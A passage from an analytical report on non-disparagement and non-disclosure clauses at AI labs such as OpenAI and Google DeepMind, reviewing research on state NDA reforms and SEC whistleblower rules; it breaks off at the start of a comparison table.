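On May 18, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the first Vox report. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a commentary on the affair, reproduces his post. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He accepted that the provision should never have existed, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

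Four days later, Vox published documents that complicated this account. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, for the company that held staff equity. The papers let that company cancel former employees' units or stop them from selling. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago", so OpenAI's managers had known of it for some weeks before Vox reported it.

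The documents are stronger evidence that Kwon knew about the condition than that Altman did. The letter Kwon signed stated it in one plain sentence, whereas a chief executive may sign long incorporation papers without reading every clause. In a 2025 court declaration supporting part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

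Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back any equity may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the threat did no harm, because a company that persuades nearly everyone to sign never has to carry it out.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* relays a New York Times report that the group accused OpenAI of using "hardball tactics", including non-disparagement agreements, to stop workers from voicing concerns. A complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, followed that summer.

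The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would let current and former staff raise concerns about its technology publicly if they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against someone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

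OpenAI had already met much of the request about non-disparagement for its own former staff. The request about confidential information was more contentious. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued publicly that granting it would damage trust inside the labs, because product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected them to go public later. His objection has some force against disclosures of confidential material, but it hardly applies to non-disparagement clauses, since a former colleague who criticises a launch using public facts has revealed nothing confidential.

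### What it costs to speak

Suppose a former employee is deciding whether to publish a criticism. Let *p* be the chance that the company enforces its clause, *L* the equity she would then lose, and *c* her legal costs, which she has to meet in any case because she needs advice before she publishes. Speaking costs her, on average,

*p* × *L* + *c*

With *p* = 5%, *L* = $2 million and *c* = $50,000, the cost is $100,000 + $50,000 = $150,000. Few people would pay that much to publish an article, even one they thought was very important, because nearly all the benefit goes to others.

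The average loss also understates the danger to someone with most of her wealth in one company. Suppose the $2 million is 85% of what she owns, as Kokotajlo's equity was, and each halving of her wealth would be equally painful. She would then pay up to about $213,000 to eliminate a 5% chance of losing her equity, more than twice the average loss of $100,000.

Refusing to sign could cost far more. Under the separation letter, employees who refused would automatically lose their units, so anyone who took it literally would have set *p* at 100% and the cost at $2 million. Kokotajlo seems to have expected to lose about that much.

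A promise not to enforce a clause lowers *p*, but it may leave the other two terms unchanged. The table's figures for the promise and the release are guesses.

| | *p* | *L* | *c* | Cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in force | 5% | $2 million | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Informal promise not to enforce it | 1% | $2 million | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Signed release from the clause | 0% | $2 million | $5,000 | $5,000 |

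After the informal promise, most of her remaining cost is legal fees, because she still needs a lawyer to tell her whether the promise binds the company, whether it covers what she wants to say, and whether a later chief executive could withdraw it. A one-page signed release would settle those questions.

The sum leaves out reasons to stay quiet that have nothing to do with the clause. Barnes, who had signed the OpenAI agreement, wrote that she could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and lawyers later told her that the agreement as a whole was probably unenforceable. She thought confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over collaborators and former colleagues, and a wish to seem neutral did more to hold researchers back. But she thought that having signed probably had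 some effect, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps her promises. Someone with that motive may stay quiet even when *p* is zero.

### Clauses that deter without a court

The best evidence that unenforceable terms change behaviour comes from non-competes. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers, which asked whether they had signed a non-compete, how they had looked for work, what offers they had received and why they had turned any down. Respondents lived in states with very different laws, so their answers could show whether the clauses affected behaviour only where courts would uphold them.

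Workers with non-competes were less likely to leave their jobs, whether or not their state enforced the clauses, and those who left were more likely to join a company that did not compete with their old one. They searched for jobs about as much as other workers and received about as many offers, but they responded differently to offers from competitors. Even in states that don't enforce non-competes, workers often named the clause as an important reason for declining these offers.

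*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), a draft of the same research, reports that a non-compete played a part in about 40% of workers' decisions to turn down a competitor's offer. Workers who expected their employer to sue and win were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to have refused an offer because of the clause. How strictly the state enforced non-competes didn't affect whether workers saw theirs as a barrier. A reminder from the employer raised the likelihood of a refusal by 39 percentage points, and once the researchers controlled for reminders, the effect of workers' beliefs about being sued and losing shrank sharply.

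These are associations. Employers may choose to remind workers they think are about to join a competitor, and a worker may blame a contract for a decision she made for other reasons. Of people who had ever signed a non-compete, 67% reported that it had never affected a decision to stay or leave. But the randomised experiment with freelance recruiters also suggests that reminders matter. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr found that many workers seemed unaware of their non-competes until the firms wrote to them after the job had ended.

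Workers are often wrong about whether their non-competes are enforceable. In a study by Prescott and Starr, about 70% of employees in states that don't enforce non-competes believed that courts would uphold them, compared with about 75% in states that do, according to a review on the law site Jotwell. Prescott and Starr (2024) concluded in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* that such mistakes probably cause workers to give up better jobs. Telling employees whether their non-competes were enforceable changed their beliefs, but many still expected the clause to influence their decisions about changing jobs.

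Employers have little reason to correct the mistake, because a void clause gives them some of the benefit of a valid one and costs them almost nothing. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) finds that non-competes are common even in states that refuse to enforce them, and that only 10% of workers negotiate over theirs.

Non-disparagement clauses could well deter people more easily than non-competes do. Workers usually gain nothing personally by breaking one, whereas ignoring a non-compete gets them a better job. Criticism is also usually public, so the employer is likely to find out. However, AI researchers can afford legal advice that most people in the survey could not, and those with strong views about AI risk may care more about speaking than the average worker cares about a job offer. Nobody has run a comparable survey on non-disparagement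 clauses at AI labs.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The same questions arose in London in late 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, resigned from Google DeepMind on October 20 over the company's military contracts. She then made public her employment contract, which barred her from criticising the company for the rest of her life. Many DeepMind employees had accepted their clause as a condition of being hired, whereas OpenAI's staff were presented with theirs when they left.

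Liguori spoke to the press anyway. She had always been ready for Google to fire her, but found "being sued by Google" a different risk (Breese, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026). Her colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and reportedly found similar clauses (Ette Media, *Public still unaware of Google's complicity*, 2026). Dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One told the Washington Post that the clause was meant to intimidate people even "if it's not enforceable" (quoted in Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

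In early November, a Google executive responded by telling UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google also changed its terms so that new hires no longer face such restrictions once they leave, but left existing contracts unchanged. Employees wanted the old wording removed, arguing that an executive's assurance left them unsure what they could safely say, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The two current employees who described the dispute to the Washington Post did so anonymously because they feared retaliation.

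The employees have a reasonable case, although the assurance does carry some weight in English law. If a company clearly promises not to enforce a contractual right and someone relies on that promise, a court can stop the company from going back on it where that would be unfair. A researcher who criticised Google this winter would therefore have a good defence. But a company can often restore its rights by giving reasonable notice, so the assurance would protect her less well if Google changed its mind in 2030.

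Even without the assurance, Google would have trouble enforcing the clause against a London researcher. To win substantial damages, it would have to show how much the criticism had cost it, which is difficult for a company worth about $3.5 trillion. To get an order silencing her before trial, it would normally have to persuade a judge that it was likely to win, under a rule that protects freedom of expression. UK whistleblowing law also overrides the clause for some disclosures. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Google threatened anyone's vested equity, so she has much less money at risk than employees leaving OpenAI did. Most of what she risks is her own legal fees and, if she loses, Google's.

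The survey evidence suggests that this may still be enough to deter people. It also suggests that Liguori's protest had an awkward side effect, because staff who had forgotten the clause now know that they signed it. For anyone who heard about the contract but not Google's assurance, the publicity may have had the same effect as a reminder from their employer.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by December 1 Google was considering amending existing contracts, and credits Liguori's campaign. With an amendment, people would no longer have to guess whether a future manager will honor an assurance given by an earlier one. Current employees would still have other reasons for caution, because the assurance covered only people who had left.

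### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Liguori told Steinhorn that, based on her own research, no other leading lab has a non-disparagement clause as restrictive as DeepMind's. That may be true today, but it would not have been in early 2024.

Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the company had put them in some severance agreements, and that some of these agreements were unclear about whether people could mention the clause. He said that Anthropic had been removing the clauses since June and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, the company added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. This protection depends on what a person wants to discuss,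 unlike OpenAI's exception of May 2024, which depended on the kind of contract they had signed.

Little is public about xAI's exit terms, but SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, has used equity in a way that resembles OpenAI's old practice. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could exclude current and former staff from share sales if it decided that they had broken company policy or acted dishonestly towards it. Terms like these don't mention criticism, but an employee with most of her savings in shares she could be barred from selling may avoid criticizing the company in case it treats that as a violation.

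Meta has gone furthest in enforcing a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a severance agreement containing one when she left in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused the company's leaders of misconduct and of courting the Chinese government. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and took the dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to court.

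Within days, an emergency arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and making disparaging statements while the case continued. The arbitrator issued the order because she had probably broken her contract, and did not decide whether her claims were true. Her publisher, which had signed no agreement with Meta, kept selling the book, and the publicity helped make it a bestseller.

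The agreement set damages of $50,000 for each breach, as a British MP told the House of Commons that September. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had not had to pay anything so far. With damages set per breach, the possible loss grows with every statement. Twenty interviews could cost $1 million, so an author who might risk publishing a book could still decide not to talk about it.

Anyone at an AI lab weighing a similar clause can now use a real case to estimate *p*. It shows that a large technology company will act against a prominent critic eight years after she left, but also that acting can bring the criticism more attention, which gives companies a reason to hold back. The case is probably a better guide to how companies treat authors of damaging memoirs than to how they would treat a researcher who writes one blog post on safety testing.

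### Why employers want these clauses

Employers' best argument for non-disparagement clauses is that they help settle disputes. When a company and an employee part on bad terms, each may fear what the other will say, and a mutual promise of silence protects both. The employee often gets money and a neutral reference. If companies could no longer buy silence, some would offer less severance, and employees who never wanted to criticize them would lose money.

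Companies also worry about false or spiteful claims. Defamation law covers false statements of fact, but a case is slow and expensive, and the harm can be hard to prove. A non-disparagement clause is simpler because the company doesn't have to show that the criticism was false. Labs have the further concern that a former insider's opinion may reveal confidential information. If someone who has seen an unreleased model calls the lab's plans reckless, rivals and investors may guess at what she saw.

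None of this explains OpenAI's terms very well. Its standard agreement went to people who had no dispute with the company, and most of them got nothing new for signing. NDAs already protect secrets and defamation law already covers lies, so a non-disparagement clause mainly adds control over honest opinions and true statements drawn from public facts. Those are the statements outsiders most need to hear about a company whose products may endanger the public.

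A lab could reserve the non-disparagement clause for negotiated settlements, pay for it, limit it to a year or two and exempt safety concerns, roughly as Anthropic has promised to do. Deciding what counts as a safety concern would be difficult. Liguori objected to military contracts and to the lack of human control over automated targeting. She would call these safety concerns, but a company's lawyers might call them political, and under a narrow exemption she would have to guess which view an arbitrator would accept.

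## What happened when US states narrowed non-disclosure agreements

Nobody has measured how much more AI researchers would say if their contracts restricted them less. The evidence on other American workers is better. In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct, and economists and accounting researchers then studied what happened to employer reviews, safety inspections, injuries and news coverage.

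### What the three laws changed

All three laws responded to the #MeToo movement, which exposed how contracts had kept victims of sexual harassment quiet for years. Most states that acted at the time dealt almost entirely with sexual harassment, but these three also covered other subjects, some more broadly than others.

| | California | New Jersey | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2019 | March 18, 2019 | January 1, 2020 |
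| What workers may describe | Any unlawful act in the workplace | Discrimination, harassment and retaliation | Discrimination, harassment and retaliation |
| Contracts covered | Terms required for a job, raise or bonus; a companion law covers settlements over sexual misconduct | Employment contracts and settlements | Employment terms that the employer imposes without negotiation |
| Older contracts | Covered, except settlements | Not covered | Not covered |

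The Illinois law is narrower than California's. It protects truthful statements about "unlawful employment practices", which the statute defines as discrimination, harassment or retaliation (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025, *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*).

The laws left trade secrets protected. From January 2019, an AI lab in San Francisco could no longer use an employment contract to stop a researcher from telling a reporter that her manager had harassed a colleague, but it could still stop her from revealing that an unreleased model had given a tester useful advice on chemical weapons.

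California extended its rule to severance agreements in January 2022. The change covered the kind of exit agreement OpenAI was using, but it protected former employees only when they described unlawful acts in the workplace. New Jersey's Supreme Court later ruled that a non-disparagement clause can't stop an employee from talking about harassment she experienced, even after a settlement, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

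### Comparing states, years and industries

Before these laws, researchers could only compare employers that used NDAs heavily with employers that didn't. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied reviews on Glassdoor, where current and former employees rate their employers from one to five stars. Their 2022 working paper of the same title shows that industries with more NDAs had better average ratings. This could be because NDAs silenced unhappy workers, or because industries with many NDAs, such as finance, also pay more and treat people better.

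A change in the law helps separate the two explanations, since it makes speaking less risky without immediately making anyone's job better or worse. But a simple comparison between states would still mislead, because California, New Jersey and Illinois also passed other reforms at about the same time, such as new harassment training, and these may have improved workplaces and raised ratings.

Sockin and his colleagues therefore added a third comparison, between industries. In their survey data, NDAs covered 41% of workers in construction but 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. Harassment training should affect both industries, whereas a limit on NDAs should have a larger effect where more people have signed one. The hypothetical figures below are changes in average rating after a law takes effect.

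| | Many NDAs | Few NDAs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that narrowed NDAs | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Other states | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

The estimate is −0.15 − (−0.01) = −0.14 stars. The first row removes anything that affected a whole state, such as training. Subtracting the second row removes anything that affected industries with many NDAs across the country. Economists call this a triple-difference design. The estimate would be wrong only if something else happened in those three states at the same time, mainly in the industries that use NDAs most.

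### Franker reviews from less hidden reviewers

Average ratings fell by about 6% after the laws took effect, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), in which Sojourner's employer, the Upjohn Institute, summarizes the published findings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the section on a job's drawbacks, but no more in the section on its good points. They also gave management about 6% more advice.

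The working paper's figures are slightly different but show how the calculation works. Its central estimate was −0.270 stars for a change from no NDAs in an industry to an NDA for every worker. The average industry has NDAs for about 60% of its workers, so the average effect was

−0.270 × 0.6 ≈ −0.16 stars

or 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews about 14% less common. The increase in mentions of harassment is large in relative terms, but only about 19 reviews in 1,000 mentioned it to begin with, so a 24% rise adds four or five.

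Reviewers also became less likely to hide their job titles. Glassdoor lets people leave the title blank, and people who post bad reviews often do. In the working paper, the share of one- to three-star reviews without a job title fell by 23%. If people had simply become angrier, they would presumably have hidden their titles more often, because a harsher review carries a greater risk of retaliation. Reduced fear better explains why ratings and concealment both fell. Job titles also make reviews more useful, since a job seeker can better judge a complaint about long hours if she knows whether a nurse or an accountant wrote it.

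The effect of narrowing NDAs is hard to detect on Glassdoor because reviewers there are anonymous, so they already had some protection from their employers. But that protection is incomplete. More than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to learn who wrote a review, although most failed. One employment lawyer advised companies to send suspected reviewers a copy of their NDA with a strong letter, because they might then delete the review.

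Sockin and colleagues think it unlikely that ratings fell because workplaces got worse. An employer that can no longer hide harassment has less reason to tolerate it, they argue, and workers can describe events from years earlier. In California, where the law covered existing contracts, many people were suddenly free to do so. The ratings fell mainly at companies that already had low ones, according to the Upjohn Institute, so the gap between good and bad employers became easier to see.

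### Complaints, inspections and injuries

A formal complaint is a bigger step than an online review because it can start an investigation. Sockin and his colleagues counted sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. Charges rose by 26% after the laws, and by more among men (33%) than women (16%). The rise among women could be due to chance, partly because their complaints had already risen the year before. Inspections prompted by complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, rose by an estimated 43%. That estimate is too uncertain to rely on, and workers also had new hazards to complain about in those years because of Covid-19.

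Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found clearer evidence by following individual workplaces. Inspections prompted by whistleblowers increased significantly in states that restricted NDAs, as did reported violations. The increase was larger in industries that use NDAs heavily. Injuries then fell at the sites OSHA had inspected.

Some of that fall may have happened anyway, because people tend to call an inspector when conditions are unusually bad, and a more normal year often follows a bad one. But injuries have also fallen at workplaces that OSHA inspected at random rather than after a complaint, so the inspections themselves probably prevented some injuries.

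Cheng and her colleagues also found that after OSHA inspected a site in a state with a new law, injuries rose at the same company's sites in states without one. Companies may have moved safety staff to the inspected site or moved dangerous work away from it. Either would mean that some of the improvement at the inspected site came from making other sites more dangerous.

This also affects how to read other studies. Suppose a company has a plant in California and another in Texas, each with 10 injuries a year. After the law, injuries fall to 8 in California and rise to 11 in Texas. Comparing the two plants suggests the law prevented 3 injuries a year, but the company as a whole has only 1 fewer.

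deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, compared sites of the same company in this way. They used a wider group of 13 states that limited NDAs between 2018 and 2020, and found that working conditions improved where the law changed. *Building Human Capital*, an earlier draft of their research, reports significant reductions in injuries, safety violations and employment violations. Bozos, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, found a similar fall in injuries after states adopted anti-SLAPP laws, which let courts quickly dismiss lawsuits meant to punish public speech. They too compared sites within companies. If companies shifted danger from one state to another, both studies overstate the overall benefit.

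Public criticism may also replace reports to the authorities. deHaan and his colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Koenraadt and others found fewer whistleblower inspections after workers wrote about safety on Glassdoor, and no improvement in the employers' safety measures. Some workers may feel they have done their part once they post a review.

### More bad news in the business press

Holstead, Huang and Pinto asked whether employees also talked more to journalists. They counted business press articles about 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021 and compared companies headquartered in California, New Jersey and Illinois with the rest.

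| Articles per company per quarter | Change after the laws |
|---|---|
| All business press articles | +0.243 |
| Non-financial articles | +0.275 |
| Financial articles | No significant change |
| Non-financial articles, companies with many employees | +0.558 |
| Non-financial articles, companies with few employees | No significant change |
| Articles that cite employees or anonymous sources | +0.015 |

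The average company had 3.9 articles a quarter, so an extra 0.243 is an increase of about 6%, or roughly one more article a year. The extra coverage was about legal disputes, crime and corporate social responsibility. The negative share of non-financial news rose by one percentage point, while the positive share didn't change significantly. Investors reacted more strongly to negative articles than before, which suggests that the articles contained new information.

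The increase in articles with inside sources is the most direct evidence that employees talked, but it is tiny: 0.015 per quarter, or about one more article every 17 years for a typical company. The count includes articles with vague attributions such as "people familiar with the matter", which may refer to lawyers or investors. The increase for articles on legal issues alone was 0.029, larger than the total, so either inside sources became rarer on other topics or the estimates are noisy. The count also misses employees who help a journalist without appearing in the article.

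The extra coverage was entirely about companies that the press already followed closely. Holstead and colleagues suggest that journalists look for sources at companies that already interest readers, and that employees of large companies feel safer talking because their employer has more people to suspect.

### Employers' responses

Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) describes research on California's companion law, which limits confidentiality in sexual misconduct settlements. The researchers did not find the dramatic harms predicted by critics, who expected companies to pay victims less once they could no longer buy silence. Survivors told the researchers that forced silence had left people isolated, afraid of being sued and struggling to find work.

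Employers in general may even have gained. deHaan and his colleagues studied about 50 million job advertisements and found that companies filled vacancies 2.14% faster in states that limited NDAs, a saving of less than a day on the average vacancy of about 38 days. They argue that when every employer can silence its staff, job seekers can learn nothing from the absence of complaints, so a good employer gets no credit for treating people well. No single company can fix this by giving up NDAs, because complaints about it would become public while its competitors stayed protected. A law binds all companies at once, much as Gilson thought California's ban on non-competes did.

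*Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that start-ups hired 8% fewer women a year in states that weakened NDAs on sexual harassment. The study followed more than 50,000 venture-backed American start-ups as 14 states made this change. The decline was concentrated among junior women, who face the most harassment, and was larger at small or mostly male firms. Start-ups in those states also became less likely to raise new venture funding, but they promoted more women to management, and more of their male managers left. Chen, Ma and Zhang think many founders reduced their legal risk by avoiding people who might have harassment to report.

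### #MeToo, publicity and chance

The #MeToo movement could have encouraged people to speak without any change in the law. Sockin and his colleagues tested this using the Harvey Weinstein scandal, which broke in October 2017, more than a year before the first law. Ratings in industries with many NDAs fell in the three states within three months of the news, but this drop had faded before the laws took effect, so the initial reaction to the scandal doesn't explain the later fall.

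#MeToo is a bigger problem for the study of news coverage. That study has no comparison between industries, so it can't separate the NDA laws from other reforms in the same states. The unchanged financial news rules out a general rise in press interest in Californian companies. But #MeToo would also have produced more stories about misconduct and left coverage of earnings alone. The result did hold when Holstead and his colleagues compared the three states only with others that voted Democratic in presidential elections, where #MeToo was presumably just as strong.

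Press coverage of NDAs explains part of the change in reviews. Newspaper coverage in the three states peaked in the year before the laws took effect. When Sockin and his colleagues controlled for this coverage, the estimated fall in ratings shrank by 20% and the estimated fall in concealment by 27%. It would be wrong to subtract this share from the effect of the laws, because much of the coverage may have been about the laws, and workers are unlikely to use a new right they have never heard of.

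The researchers also checked some less obvious explanations. All three states raised their minimum wage at about the same time, but accounting for earnings changed the results little. Glassdoor made job titles harder to leave blank in December 2018, just before California's law took effect, but concealment shifted similarly in other states and in industries with few NDAs. The researchers found no sign that companies had planted more fake reviews.

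Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation. Sockin and his colleagues randomly assigned the three reforms to states 500 times, and about 5% of these imaginary reforms seemed to reduce ratings by more than the real ones did. Although the study has millions of reviews, only three states changed their laws, which limits how certain its results can be. The results for New Jersey alone were not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since its law was the narrowest, but it means the conclusion depends mainly on California and Illinois.

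Studies of reviews, inspections and news all found more negative information after the laws changed. The studies used different data but covered the same few states and years, so their findings are not fully independent. Even so, the NDAs had probably been keeping some people quiet.

### How far this applies to AI labs

The leading Californian labs have been subject to one of these laws since 2019, or since their founding if that was later, yet until 2024 OpenAI still had staff sign away their right to criticise it. The laws protect people who report unlawful acts, but much of the conduct that worries AI researchers is lawful. A lab may be acting lawfully when it halves the time it spends on safety tests or releases a model its own testers distrust. A law that did the same for warnings about AI would have to cover lawful but dangerous conduct, which is much harder to define than harassment.

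If a law did cover such warnings, the effect might be somewhat larger at AI labs than in the average industry. According to an estimate collected by Arnow-Richman and colleagues, 73% of workers in computer or mathematical jobs have an NDA or something like it, compared with the 60% used for the average industry. If the effect grows in proportion to NDA coverage, it would be about a fifth larger. But AI researchers are easier to identify, which might reduce the effect, since anonymity seems to matter a great deal.

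The leading labs resemble the companies that produced the extra news, since they employ thousands of people and journalists follow them closely. The number of people who know a secret is a better guide to a source's safety, though, than the lab's size or press coverage. Hundreds of employees may know that a manager bullies people, but perhaps eight know why a model failed a test for dangerous biological knowledge. If details of the test appear in a newspaper, the lab has only those eight to question. A new law might therefore produce more complaints about a lab's culture or rushed launches than about specific test results. Sockin and his colleagues found no clear difference between small and large employers in the effect on reviews, which is some reason for optimism, but a review can describe a general problem without revealing who wrote it.

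The fall in injuries may not carry over to AI labs. Workers who called OSHA could expect an inspector who knew the rules and could enter the building and fine the company. The United States has no comparable inspectors for dangerous AI models. A researcher who speaks out has to rely on publicity, and the evidence is mixed on whether publicity alone makes workplaces safer.

Cheng's finding about sites in other states suggests another risk. If a lab's California staff were free to discuss a hazardous project, the lab could move it to an office where contracts still stopped staff from discussing it. The American laws don't cover Google DeepMind's London researchers, for example. AI projects are probably easier to move than factories, although the people who know how to run them may not want to go.

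Safer labs might gain from freer speech, for the reasons that deHaan and his colleagues give. Suppose half of all labs are safe and worth 10 to a business customer, and half are unsafe and worth 4. If nobody can speak, customers can't tell them apart and value every lab at the average, 7. A lab gains nothing by becoming safe. Now suppose staff at an unsafe lab reveal the problem 60% of the time. Of every 100 labs, 50 are safe and quiet, 20 are unsafe and quiet, and 30 are exposed. Customers will value a quiet lab at

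(50 × 10 + 20 × 4) / 70 ≈ 8.3

An unsafe lab can now expect 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8.3 ≈ 5.7, so becoming safe is worth about 2.6. The benefit depends on customers caring about safety and believing what former staff tell them. It disappears if staff at safe labs complain just as often. This could happen because a lab with a large safety team has more people to notice problems.

Narrowing non-disclosure agreements may affect hiring less than it affects customers. deHaan and his colleagues found no significant change in how quickly companies filled highly skilled jobs, presumably because experienced people can ask friends what an employer is like. AI researchers often have former colleagues at several labs, so they can ask even more easily. Customers, investors and governments usually don't have such friends, so they would learn more from public criticism.

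Labs could also respond as the start-ups in Chen's study did, by avoiding people who might cause trouble. A lab that can no longer silence its safety researchers might hire fewer of them, prefer candidates who have never criticised an employer, or stop inviting safety staff to important meetings, as Joshua Achiam warned when he objected to the Right to Warn letter. Such a lab would receive fewer complaints because fewer of its staff would know what was wrong. Outsiders could detect some of this by tracking the number and seniority of each lab's safety researchers, but they couldn't see who was left out of meetings.

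## Which warnings the law protects in spite of a contract

Some laws let people report a danger or a crime whatever they have promised their employer. These laws void the contract term that forbids the report, forbid retaliation, or do both. An engineer who has left a lab mainly needs the term to be void, because the lab can no longer fire her but could still sue her. An engineer who still works there also needs protection from retaliation, because the lab could dismiss her or keep her off the next project even if it can't sue her. Lawyers call a report a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the person for making it.

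Most of these laws grew out of frauds and accidents, so they protect reports of broken rules better than warnings about lawful risks.

### The SEC's rule and OpenAI's contracts

The best-tested American rule against silencing employees comes from financial regulation. In 2010, Congress created a whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The next year, the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Even threatening to enforce an NDA against such a report breaks the rule.

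The SEC first enforced its rule against impeding whistleblowers in 2015, when it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000, according to the National Law Review's *SEC's Record Sanction Against JP Morgan for Impeding Whistleblowing*. The law firm BakerHostetler describes several later cases, which involved a wide range of clauses.

| Company and year | What the contract did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
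| KBR, 2015 | Threatened to discipline staff who discussed internal investigations without approval | $130,000 |
| Brink's, 2022 | Banned disclosure of business information, with no exception for the SEC | $400,000 |
| Activision Blizzard, 2023 | Made former staff tell the company if the SEC contacted them | $35 million, partly for other failings |
| D.E. Shaw, 2023 | Made leavers declare that they had filed no complaints before they got their deferred pay | $10 million |
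| Monolith Resources, 2023 | Made leavers give up any whistleblower reward | $225,000 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | Stopped clients who accepted settlements from contacting the SEC on their own initiative | $18 million |
| Foot Locker, 2026 | Made leavers give up any whistleblower reward | $148,000 |

The SEC's enforcement has come in bursts. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan’s ‘Eye-Opening’ Penalty Signals SEC Whistleblower Focus* counts a wave of cases in 2016 and none in 2020. In September 2024 the SEC charged seven public companies at once over their separation agreements. According to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), it settled no such case after January 2025 until Foot Locker's in May 2026, which was the first under its current chairman, Paul Atkins.

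The SEC can act against a company whose contracts discourage whistleblowing without finding anyone who stayed silent because of them. Foot Locker's agreements allowed departing staff to talk to the agency, but about 148 people gave up any reward for doing so in return for severance pay. Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each agreement, even though the SEC acknowledged in *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) that it knew of nobody whom the clause had deterred, and that the company had begun removing it before the agency got in touch.

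OpenAI's old exit agreements seemed to fit this pattern. On July 1, 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that staff had to keep the agreements secret and give up whistleblower rewards. The SEC had already penalised other companies for similar terms, including Monolith, a private company like OpenAI. That summer, Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations it had faced (Grassley, 2024).

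The SEC has not announced any case against OpenAI over the agreements. It rarely announces that it has closed an investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether it found the agreements lawful, dropped the matter or never took it up. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, according to its *Whistleblower Protections*, so former employees can't bring the case themselves.

A penalty might not have hurt much anyway. At Foot Locker's rate, 500 agreements would have cost OpenAI

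500 × $1,000 = $500,000

or about a quarter of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo alone expected to lose by refusing to sign. D.E. Shaw's penalty shows that the SEC can demand far more. The rule probably does most of its work earlier, when a company's lawyers add an exception for regulators to their standard contract.

Rule 21F-17 covers only violations of securities law. An employee can tell the SEC that her lab misled investors by claiming to test every model thoroughly, but she probably has nothing to report if the lab honestly tells them that it has cut its testing in half. Dodd-Frank's separate ban on retaliation is narrower still, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only people who have gone to the SEC, which excludes an engineer who tells only her manager.

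### California, New York, the EU and the UK

Other laws cover dangers to the public directly, but they differ on almost every other point.

| | Who is covered | What counts | Who may receive the report | Effect on contracts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
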